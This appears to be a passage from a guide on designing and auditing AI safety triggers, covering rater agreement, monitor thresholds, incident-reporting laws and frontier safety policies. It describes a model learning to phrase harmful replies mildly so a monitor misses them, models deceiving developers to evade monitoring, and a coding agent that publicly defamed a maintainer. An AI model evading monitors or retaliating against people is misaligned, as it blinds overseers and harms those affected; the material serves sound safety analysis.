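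They also used the simulated version to test the common belief that vague wording wins wider support because everyone can read their own view into it. In four online consultations, one on Uber in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, they compared each proposal's ambiguity with its support in whichever of two opposing groups liked it less. None showed a stable positive relationship. In the energy consultation, more ambiguous proposals tended to have less support, with rank correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 over the range where the result was statistically significant.

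In a British experiment on finding common ground, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. These are correlations, and nobody checked the simulated scores against people in either setting. The Austrian and Taiwanese proposals were also machine translations. Still, a committee that keeps a trigger vague to win people over shouldn't assume that it will work. (There are other arguments for deliberate vagueness, such as leaving room for unforeseen cases.)

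### Reading the disagreements

A low kappa or a high DELTA score doesn't show why the raters disagreed, and taking a majority vote hides the reason. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes. A rater may have misunderstood the task, which calls for better instructions or training. The policy may be unclear, which calls for a rewrite. Or the raters may hold different values, in which case somebody has to decide whose view the rule should follow.

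Asking raters to explain their labels takes time, and people often give inaccurate accounts of how they reached a decision, so the researchers inferred each rater's working rules from the labels themselves. A language model marked which features each conversation contained, such as the chatbot changing the subject. A program then found a short set of rules that reproduced the rater's labels, in the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C and D are". The researchers call this set of rules an annotator policy model. They made another from safety experts' labels and looked for rules that a rater followed but the experts did not.

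They applied the method to 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had replied safely. In terms of the nine decisions, these raters were judging the wrong unit, so rewriting the definition of "unsafe" would not have helped.

Other raters understood the task but found a gap in the policy. When a user said something offensive, the chatbot sometimes changed the subject instead of objecting. The experts counted this as safe, but some raters did not. The policy didn't settle the question, so it is hard to call either side wrong. The same disagreement arose when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

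Differences between groups of raters were harder to classify as the result of unclear wording or different values. When one user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, the chatbot responded kindly and asked whether he had seen Mount Everest. Millennials judged this response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A clearer policy could settle the case, but only by taking one side, and the researchers admit that the two causes are often hard to tell apart.

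Their method found differences they had planted. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules showed which was which. But on a set of replies about drugs and weapons, the inferred rules predicted only 71% to 83% of the labels that five language models gave, so they are more useful as hints about where to look than as a record of how anyone thinks. An author with twenty disputed cases can probably learn as much by reading them.

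### Two remedies from the law

Courts have long had to apply unclear rules consistently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows two methods from the legal system. One is to tell the judges how to read a rule, and the other is to rewrite the rule.

The researchers took 56 rules from the principles that the AI company Anthropic had published for its Claude models and asked five other language models whether real chatbot replies complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the replies. The models split on more than 85% of replies for a rule about recognising a right to equality and fair treatment. The researchers also used entropy, as in the calendar rule, as a finer measure of disagreement. A four–one split among five models scores 0.72 bits and a three–two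 split scores 0.97.

The researchers also tested instructions on how to read a rule. They tried twelve strategies based on legal practice, such as keeping narrowly to the text or following the rule's purpose, and gave all five models the same strategy each time. On the five most divisive rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction. Many of the strategies reduced disagreement over a rule about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about desiring solely humanity's benefit. An author who adds a note on how to read a trigger should therefore test the note as well.

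To test rewriting, the researchers had a small language model propose new wordings and kept those that reduced disagreement. Here one larger model played all the judges, reading each rule under the twelve strategies in turn. These are the average entropies over 5,000 conversations that the researchers had set aside for the final test:

| Original: the reply must | Entropy | Revised: the reply must | Entropy |
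|---|---|---|---|
| oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | not infringe them | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought and related rights | 0.317 | contain nothing that violates them | 0.051 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
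| minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

When one of twelve readings disagrees with the rest, the entropy is about 0.41. The fourth rule therefore went from the equivalent of one dissenting reading in every conversation to one in about every twelve conversations.

These are big reductions, but in the first three rows the revision turned a duty into a prohibition. A strict reader would fail a pancake recipe under the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but everyone would pass it under the revision because it doesn't promote torture. (The paper's discussion of this example reverses the two versions.) Much of the improvement may therefore have come from making the rule easier to satisfy. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but an author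 who wanted a chatbot to speak out against torture would see one.

### Rules with several parts

Raters can agree on whether each condition in a rule is met and still disagree about whether the rule applies. This could happen with the "Human Assurance Protocol", which lists three conditions with no "and" or "or" between them to show whether all must be met or just one.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured a similar effect. They used a language model to extract "constitutions", or lists of principles, from people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies. They applied each list to new pairs in different ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and picked a reply. In another, the model judged the pair on each principle separately, and a program counted the votes. Given identical principles, these two methods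 picked the same reply only 73.4% of the time. Chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is about 0.47.

The researchers then dropped weak principles and rewrote mediocre ones, using examples of where the principles had succeeded and failed. Agreement rose to 78.4%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true gain could be smaller or larger than the measured one.

With the original principles, the language model that read the whole list also matched people's choices slightly more often than the vote count did (64.5% against 60.7%). The researchers suggest that the model was filling gaps in the list with its own preferences. A developer could easily mistake the higher match rate for evidence that the written rule is good, but a later model with different preferences will produce different results from the same rule.

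### Predicting disputes from the wording

Catching bad wording before testing a rule with raters would save time. Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, a 2026 newsletter post by Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal, describes an attempt to do this for prediction markets. Each contract has written rules for deciding who has won, and traders can dispute the outcome, so there is a public record of which rules caused trouble.

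Hall and Paschal collected 10,000 of these rules. They had a language model score each one from 0 (clear) to 3 (severely ambiguous) on ten possible flaws, then trained a statistical model to predict disputes from the scores. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, neither in its training data, the statistical model identified the disputed one about three times in four (an AUC of roughly 0.75). Contracts with the worst grade were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those with the best.

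The main flaws were a vague question, doubt about which person or thing counted, and no named source for settling the matter. Deciding on the observable, the unit and the instrument beforehand would have prevented most of them.

This result is especially useful because it concerns real disputes, whereas the other studies asked raters to judge cases for research. It seems to conflict with Dong and colleagues' finding that language models are poor at rating ambiguity directly. The results may differ because Hall and Paschal asked about ten specific flaws and then used actual disputes to learn which ones mattered. A developer whose triggers have never caused a recorded dispute couldn't use disputes to identify the flaws that matter.

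Hall and Paschal point out that some events may be hard both to judge and to write rules for, in which case better wording would prevent fewer disputes than the figures suggest. The language model's training data may also have included which contracts ended in disputes, so Hall and Paschal plan to test the model on contracts that nobody has settled yet.

### When agreement is misleading

Raters who train together can learn to make the same mistake. Suppose four raters spend a week discussing transcripts and decide that swearing counts as being very upset. Their kappa rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The chatbot now pauses when someone swears happily about a football result, and all four raters agree that it should. Neither kappa nor DELTA can detect this mistake, because both measure only how well the raters agree with one another.

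The written rule hasn't improved either, because it doesn't include the team's decision about swearing. The author can check for unwritten decisions like this by giving the rule to four people who have never met the team. If they agree with each other much less than the team members do, the team is relying on something it never wrote down. Once the author adds it to the rule, other people can object to it.

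Raters can misread a rule in the same way without having trained together. In Oesterling and colleagues' study, some raters judged the whole conversation instead of the reply. They would have agreed with one another that a polite refusal was unsafe if the user had been abusive, so a panel made up only of such raters would have had a high kappa.

Language models used as raters can agree because they are alike. Ten copies of one model at a temperature of zero will give nearly identical answers about any rule, including "pause on breath failure". Clifford and colleagues had models judge which reply a principle favoured. Even with some randomness, a model agreed with its own earlier judgement 80.5% of the time, while different models agreed with each other only 72% to 73% of the time.

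One model given different instructions can't replace a varied panel. He and colleagues' five models disagreed about the rule on equality for more than 85% of replies. When a single model read that rule under the twelve strategies, its judgments were among the most consistent for any of the 56 rules, with an entropy of at most 0.029. The rewriting experiment used the same model, so its low scores don't show that different models, let alone different people, would agree on the new wordings.

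Using models from several companies helps, but the models can still share biases. All five models used by He and colleagues tended to read rules broadly. An author who relies on model raters should therefore have people judge a sample of the same cases, including some on which all the models agreed, because a mistake they all make won't show up as a disagreement.

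## Testing whether the trigger fires on the right cases

Raters who share a mistake will agree with each other, so finding it requires comparing their ratings with something outside the panel, such as what later happened to the user or the verdict of a specialist who spent an hour on each case. The comparison can reveal misses, which are dangerous cases that didn't meet the trigger, and false alarms, which are harmless cases that did.

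### Trading misses for false alarms

Suppose a monitor gives every chatbot session a danger score from 0 to 100 and alerts a member of staff when the score exceeds a threshold. The chatbot has 100,000 sessions in a month, of which 100 are truly dangerous. The developer tries three thresholds and gets these results (the figures are invented):

| Threshold | Dangerous sessions caught | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
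|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 200 | 29% |
| 50 | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 99 | 1 | 9,990 | 1.0% |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both, the developer would need a score that better separates cases that should fire the trigger from cases that should not.

The right threshold depends on what happens when the trigger fires. Lowering it from 80 to 50 catches 15 more dangerous sessions and adds 1,798 false alarms, or about 120 for each extra catch. Lowering it from 50 to 20 adds about 2,000 false alarms for each extra catch. Reaching one more person in danger may justify 120 unnecessary alarms if the chatbot responds by asking whether the user is all right, but probably not if the response is a visit from the police.

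### When danger is rare

At the middle threshold, the monitor catches 95% of dangerous sessions and gives a false alarm in only 2% of harmless ones. Most people would expect an alarm from such a monitor to be real. But there are 999 harmless sessions for every dangerous one:

0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms

0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 false alarms

95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

Only about one alarm in 22 is real because the base rate, the share of all cases that are dangerous, is just one in 1,000. If the developer tested the same monitor on 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sessions, the monitor would raise 95 true alarms and 2 false ones, and the developer could truthfully report that 98% of its alarms were real. Like kappa, that figure means little without the mix of cases used to calculate it.

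Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The monitor classifies 97,997 of the 100,000 sessions correctly (98.0%), but a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9% correctly.

The monitor is still useful. Someone who reads all 2,093 flagged sessions will find 95 of the 100 dangerous ones, whereas reading the same number at random would turn up about two. But reading them takes 174 hours at five minutes each, and a reader who has found nothing in the last 20 sessions may start to skim. The developer could pass the flagged sessions to a second monitor with the same error rates. If the two monitors' mistakes were independent, which is unlikely, about 130 sessions would remain flagged, 90 of them dangerous.

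### What a clean test shows

Suppose a tester gives the monitor 300 dangerous sessions and it catches every one. Its miss rate could still be above zero. If the monitor missed 1% of dangerous sessions, the chance of a clean run in 300 independent trials would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5%. The tester can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. Thirty clean trials support a limit of 10%, and a claim of one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

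The failure has to be possible in every trial. If the tester had drawn 300 sessions at random from the month's log, there would have been a 74% chance that none of them was dangerous, in which case the monitor could not have missed anything.

The trials also have to be independent. If the tester wrote 30 messages and reworded each one ten times, the 300 trials may provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones. If the developer adjusts the monitor after a miss, the next test needs new sessions, just as a reworded rule needs new cases.

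The most serious problem is that real cases may differ from test cases. Suppose the developer's staff wrote all 300 sessions in standard English. A fifth of the dangerous sessions in real use are in slang or another language, and the monitor misses half of those. Its real miss rate is then at least

0.2 × 0.5 = 10%,

ten times the limit that the test seemed to establish. Another 3,000 sessions by the same staff would lower the calculated limit to 0.1% and leave the real rate where it was. The 95% confidence applies only to the kind of case that the tester sampled. It is better to take cases from real logs, and to test each important group of users separately, although each group then needs 300 cases of its own.

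### Keyword triggers

A trigger can be completely precise and still pick out the wrong cases. Take the rule "If a message contains 'die', 'kill' or 'ending it', the chatbot shall reply with the number of a crisis line." A program can check it instantly, and any two raters will agree about every message. These three messages show how badly it can do:

| Message | Trigger met? | Is the user at risk? |
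|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a frozen program?" | Yes | No |
| "This queue will be the death of me, I could die" | Yes | No |
| "I've found someone to take the dog and written to everyone" | No | Quite possibly |

Keyword rules against dangerous requests can flag harmless requests and miss dangerous ones. For example, a rule that triggers on the word "kill" would flag a gardener asking how to kill slugs but miss a poisoner who asks about doses without using the word.

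*When Safety Filters Abandon Users* describes a false alarm. A user who was discussing art materials wrote "Yes canvas I'm just dye", and the chatbot gave a crisis response. A filter that matched only the exact word "die" would have ignored the message. One that allows for misspellings would help some people in real distress, but it would also make more mistakes like this one. The post is an anecdote, and its author inferred the keyword filter without access to the system. The author tried three prompts, all meant to be harmless, and rated the replies on a home-made "witness score" that rewards clarifying questions. Three prompts are too few to establish how often a filter gives false alarms, and harmless prompts can't show whether it misses real distress.

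Measuring misses is harder because it requires reading messages that the filter didn't flag. Suppose a filter flags 500 of 100,000 messages, and reviewers decide that 50 of the 500 came from people at risk. They then read a random sample of 1,000 of the 99,500 unflagged messages and find none from people at risk. By the rule of three, up to about 0.3% of the unflagged messages, or about 300, could still be from people at risk. The filter may therefore have caught anywhere from 50 out of about 350 at-risk messages to all of them.

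### When people or models adapt to the trigger

Error rates also change once somebody has a reason to avoid the trigger. Social media users who expect a filter to catch "kill" write "unalive" instead, so a filter that worked well last year misses their posts. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

A model can come to avoid a trigger without anybody intending it. Suppose a developer trains three versions of a chatbot and counts how often the monitor flags a dangerous reply:

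| Version | Dangerous replies | Caught by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A (the original) | 100 | 95 |
| B (safer) | 60 | 57 |
| C (as dangerous as A, but milder in its wording) | 100 | 10 |

A developer who keeps the version with the fewest alarms will keep version C. Alarms fall by almost 90%, but only because the monitor now catches 10% of harmful replies instead of 95%. The number of harmful replies stays the same. Training that penalises each alarm gradually has the same effect, because it rewards a harmless reply and an undetected harmful one equally.

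Training the calendar assistant to ask fewer questions could have the same effect, if the model learned to give one interpretation ten times.

The developer can guard against this by measuring the catch rate again after every round of training, on sessions not used in the training, and by having people read a sample of the sessions that raised no alarm. Training changes the model, so earlier results may no longer apply.

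### Three legal definitions of an incident

Legislators face the same choices when they decide which incidents a company must report. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, contain reporting triggers. So does the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares all three.

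Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The third trigger, infringement of obligations, is too loose to test in an emergency. Suppose a company's recruitment tool ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men. Somebody would have to list the relevant obligations, work out what infringes each one, and find signs of infringement in the company's data before an engineer could decide whether the trigger had been met. A court can take years to do this, but a reporting rule requires an answer within days. "Serious harm" to health has the lesser problem of being vague.

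Under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Harm resulting from such a risk is a "critical safety incident". Large developers must report one within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury, according to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

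The 50-person threshold in *California SB 53* (2025) is easy to apply, but it misses a lot of harm. An AI-run cyberattack that seriously injured 40 people and did $900 million of damage would fall below both that threshold and the $1 billion threshold for damage. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, a fall in share value doesn't count towards the $1 billion. Some of the law's exclusions are much less exact than its numbers. For example, it excludes harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it, but gives no measure of material contribution.

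Other parts of the definition have a much lower threshold. If somebody steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the developer loses control of it, one death or bodily injury is enough, even though the law omits some other incidents that harm 40 people. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can meet the trigger without any injury, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

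DORA uses several moderate thresholds instead of one very high one. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), firms classify an incident by the clients affected, its duration, its geographical spread, the data lost, the importance of the service and the economic cost. According to Gomez and colleagues, an incident is "major" if it affects a critical service and crosses set thresholds, such as affecting more than 10% of clients or more than 100,000 of them, lasting more than 24 hours, reaching two or more EU countries, or costing more than €100,000.

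The rules also state whom to count. Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* reproduces the text, which defines affected clients as people or companies that couldn't use the service or that suffered from the incident, including third parties whom the client's contract names as beneficiaries. Suppose a payment app with 2 million customers fails for 26 hours and 150,000 of them can't pay. The firm could tell from its own records the next morning that the incident is major, because it affected more than 100,000 people and lasted more than 24 hours, even though only 7.5% of customers were affected.

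Incidents are easier to detect under DORA than under the other two, because a bank can see that its own service is down, while an AI developer usually can't see what a user did after closing the chat. SB 53 also targets catastrophes, so legislators presumably meant to leave smaller incidents to other laws. But a regulator who relied on SB 53 to learn about AI incidents in general would miss most of them.

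### A stress test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues, who worked in a taskforce at the organisation Arcadia Impact and at The Future Society, a think tank, also wrote a trigger of their own. It decides when an AI incident needs an international response. Whoever assesses an incident goes through eight criteria in order, and the outcome is "escalate" (mobilise other countries), "alert" (share information or offer help) or "discard":

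| Criterion | What follows |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | If not, discard |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | If not, discard |
| 3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody steal its weights, or did its developer lose control? | If so, escalate at once |
| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | If so, assess the whole group together |
| 5. Has harm of a recognised kind reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
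| 6. Does containing the spread require other countries? | If so, escalate |
| 7. Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Was there a near miss that could have been severe and could happen in other systems? | If so, alert; otherwise discard |

The third criterion resembles part of the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks. For most outbreaks, a country answers four questions and must notify the organisation if at least two of the answers are yes. A country must always report cases of four specific diseases, including smallpox, without going through the questions.

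For the seventh criterion, the researchers use a number D, the share of the earlier state that nobody can restore, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). They assess D separately for stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, repairing it technically and repairing the effects on society. For example, if somebody has planted false material in a model's training data, the developer may be able to block the source quickly, so D is near 0 for stopping the harm. Repairing the model could mean retraining it from scratch, which would be prohibitively expensive, so D for technical repair could be close to 1. Early on, the assessor uses the highest value of D consistent with the evidence in order to miss fewer cases, even though this causes more false alarms.

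The researchers then walked ten real incidents through the criteria:

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate | Spread across at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Security researchers got into the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
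| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate | Cross-border spread, with deaths |
| A coding agent publicly defamed a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Could be severe at scale |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
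| OpenAI allegedly flagged a user's violent chats but did not alert police before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | No evidence that AI was a cause |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-written news | Escalate | Severity of the whole group |
| A network linked to the same agency planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate | Severity of the whole group |

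They also changed the facts to see when the outcome would change. If a chatbot had helped with the ricin, the case would have been escalated immediately under the third criterion. The Moltbook database contained about 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents that could spend money. Its owners fixed the vulnerability within hours, but if thieves had used the tokens to make payments, the outcome would have been "escalate".

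The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI clearly played a part, and less well when harm built up over thousands of conversations. Nobody could say whether a particular user would have become ill without the chatbot, so it was unclear whether the first criterion was met. The assessor had to discard the ricin case because nobody knew whether AI had played a part, and the researchers ask whether such cases need a "hold for investigation" outcome.

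The exercise can't measure the criteria's miss rate or false-alarm rate because the same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and applied the rules. Measuring either rate requires an independent judgement about which incidents deserved an international response. The team also deliberately picked unusual cases, so the exercise can't show how many alarms the criteria would trigger in a month of ordinary incidents.

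The most useful results may be two inconsistencies that the researchers don't list as findings. The paper proposes that the second criterion exclude no domains, but the test discards the military case, probably the most severe of the ten, because of a military exclusion. The paper also gives the Grok images a combined severity of 3 in one place and 4 to 5 in another. The threshold is 4, so the fifth criterion escalates the incident under the second score but not the first. If the people who wrote a rule can reach two answers about one incident, a duty officer applying it at night will probably be no more consistent.

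### Why triggers miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify three features of a trigger that lead to misses when developers are responsible for reporting.

One problem is that a trigger may require confirmed harm. Suppose somebody steals a model's weights on 1 March and uses them in an attack that injures people in another country in September. The developer may know about the theft within hours but never hear of the injuries. Under SB 53, the theft is reportable on this ground only if it results in death or bodily injury. The proposed fix is the third criterion, which triggers on the theft itself.

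Earlier triggers bring more false alarms, since many thefts and threats would have led to no further harm. In the Canadian case, according to the paper, OpenAI had closed the user's account for violent activity but didn't call the police because the case didn't meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk. A lower threshold might have led to a warning about this user, but also to warnings about many people who were writing crime novels or venting. The researchers limit their immediate triggers to cases where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see the whole chain of events. This restriction is sensible, but they have no figures on how many false alarms would remain.

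Triggers can also miss cases when assessors judge each incident separately. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of the images an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 on the severity scale, and neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a rule for combining related incidents. The fourth criterion groups incidents that occur within a time window and share a technical cause, a type of behaviour or a setting. However, the Russian incidents stretched over two years, and an assessor would never group them if each one came after the previous window had closed.

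Some harms are continuous, with no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Because people use ChatGPT all over the world, the sixth criterion would be met every week, so meeting it would provide no information. The researchers suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.09%, the trigger would be met at about 640,000 users. But if the figure stayed at 500,000, the trigger would never be met, so setting the tolerance means deciding how much harm to treat as normal, which each developer currently does for itself.

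The third feature is a threshold in legal language that nobody has translated into measurements, such as the AI Act's clause on fundamental rights. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, recommend choosing measurable proxies before an incident occurs and testing them on real cases in tabletop exercises. For serious psychological harm, a proxy might be the number of users whose messages suggest delusions on three days in a week. Any such proxy needs the same checks as a keyword filter. A developer that has to report high numbers also has a reason to train its model, or adjust its classifier, until the numbers are low.

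Even a well-written trigger depends on definitions and data that may not exist. Somebody has to observe the facts and use a definition to sort them by kind and degree of harm before anyone can compare the result with a threshold. The severity scale in the test had no good category for emotional dependence or loss of dignity, and it scored the Grok images of children no higher than those of adults. Gaps in the data were worse. The Russian influence campaign left no signal in any developer's systems, so no threshold could have made a developer report it. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media audits revealed the campaign.

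## Auditing the triggers that AI developers have published

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that requires stronger safeguards when an AI's abilities reach specified levels, called capability thresholds. An auditor can examine these triggers without waiting for an incident, because the wording is public and testers can try a model at any time.

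### Five steps for an auditor

1. Obtain the exact wording in force on the date in question.
2. Find the test that decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.
3. Rerun the test, or inspect its records.
4. Check who could change the wording or the result.
5. Check that the response followed.

An auditor investigating a night last March in the boiler room would first check whether the notice already read 10 bar that night. She would then test the gauge with a pump, ask whether the operator could adjust the gauge or reprint the notice, and look in the log for the time the burner went off. If she skipped the first step, she could blame the operator for ignoring a rule that the owner didn't post until June.

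### The wording in force on the date

Anthropic has issued at least nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The last of these, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), has a changelog at the back that describes each revision. Anthropic (2026) also keeps the older versions on a web page, so finding the right text takes a few minutes.

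Whether a threshold has been met can depend on which version of the policy an auditor uses. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In version 3.2, part of the condition was that AI capabilities improve at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires improvement at double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without such help.

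Suppose capabilities once improved by 10 points a year on some index without help from AI. Without AI they would now improve by only 5 points a year, because the easy gains have run out, but with AI doing much of the research they still improve by 10. This met that part of the condition as it stood on 7 July, because 10 is double the current rate without AI, but not as it stood on 8 July, because 10 is only equal to the earlier rate. Anthropic explains that it wants to catch the start of a dramatic acceleration, and that steady progress gives no strong reason to expect one. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

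In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert teams with moderate resources. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic conceded in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that this wording, taken at face value, already applied to that model and many others. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading didn't match the risk the company had in mind. It replaced the wording in May.

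An auditor who applied the text literally in April would therefore have recorded a crossing, although the developer recorded none. The new wording is clearer. It covers models that a well-resourced team could use in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and a footnote gives "hundreds" as an example of a small number. But if a developer can set aside the literal meaning of its trigger and then amend it, an auditor can rarely show that it broke the rule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, at least lists both changes near the front.

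### Numbers and tests

The OpenAI wordings below date from April 2025 and the Google DeepMind ones from September 2025. Anterola and colleagues still used both in July 2026. An auditor should check for later versions, particularly from OpenAI, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was going to rewrite its safety rules.

| Threshold | Key words | Number? | Test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | "double the rate of progress" | Yes | No |
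| OpenAI, automated AI research | a new model generation in "1/5th the wall-clock time" | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | No | No |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Only as examples | No |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI | "extensive access to sensitive assets" | No | No |
| OpenAI, biology (High) | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | No | No |
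| OpenAI, cyber (High) | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | No | No |
| OpenAI, cyber (Critical) | attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, biology | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | No | No |

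None of these eleven thresholds has a test, and only two have a number.

Anthropic does explain what its number means. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind its models by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. But the policy doesn't name an index of "aggregate capabilities" on which to measure this. The trigger can also be met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, a model that could do their work for $4 billion would qualify and one that needed $6 billion would not. An auditor could easily compare the costs, but she would have no agreed way to show that the model could do the work.

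OpenAI sets its threshold at a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Its example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3. Developers choose when to give a model a new name, so an auditor would need some other way to tell whether a later step was as big.

Some numerical thresholds with tests exist outside the policies. Anthropic has run trials of how much its models help people with biological protocols, and set a score ratio of 2 in advance as a warning sign. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97. The samples were small and no confidence intervals were published, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may be due to chance. Anthropic's policy also doesn't make this ratio decisive, because the company stopped requiring prespecified tests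 in October 2024.

That same month, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest round of model evaluations three days late, breaking a rule in its policy that required them every three months. Anyone who knew the completion date could have found this out. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic wrote that showing a model had not reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, and nobody outside the company could have shown that conclusion to be wrong.

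### Who decides, and what has to follow

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the officer decides how to interpret it when that takes judgement. They can't amend the policy alone, because the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the directors.

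Outside reviewers are a partial check. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, they receive a nearly complete version of its Risk Report, and they may publish their disagreements. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, which evaluates AI models, questioned the Risk Report's method but agreed that the risk was low. However, the policy requires a full review only if the report omits important information and Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. This threshold is the hardest to apply, and if Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model has not crossed it, the outsiders who might have corrected the mistake may not be brought in unless the trust asks for a review. A separate yearly audit checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures (verification), but not whether its conclusions were right (validation).

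The response is conditional too. Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following the recommendations alone. It promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk. If one rival is close behind and hasn't contained the risk, Anthropic can cross the threshold and continue without breaking its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by a research centre on AI governance, argues that admitting such constraints is better than keeping promises that the company wouldn't follow in practice. That is reasonable, but it gives the auditor a second trigger to check, and she would need evidence of how far along the competitors are.

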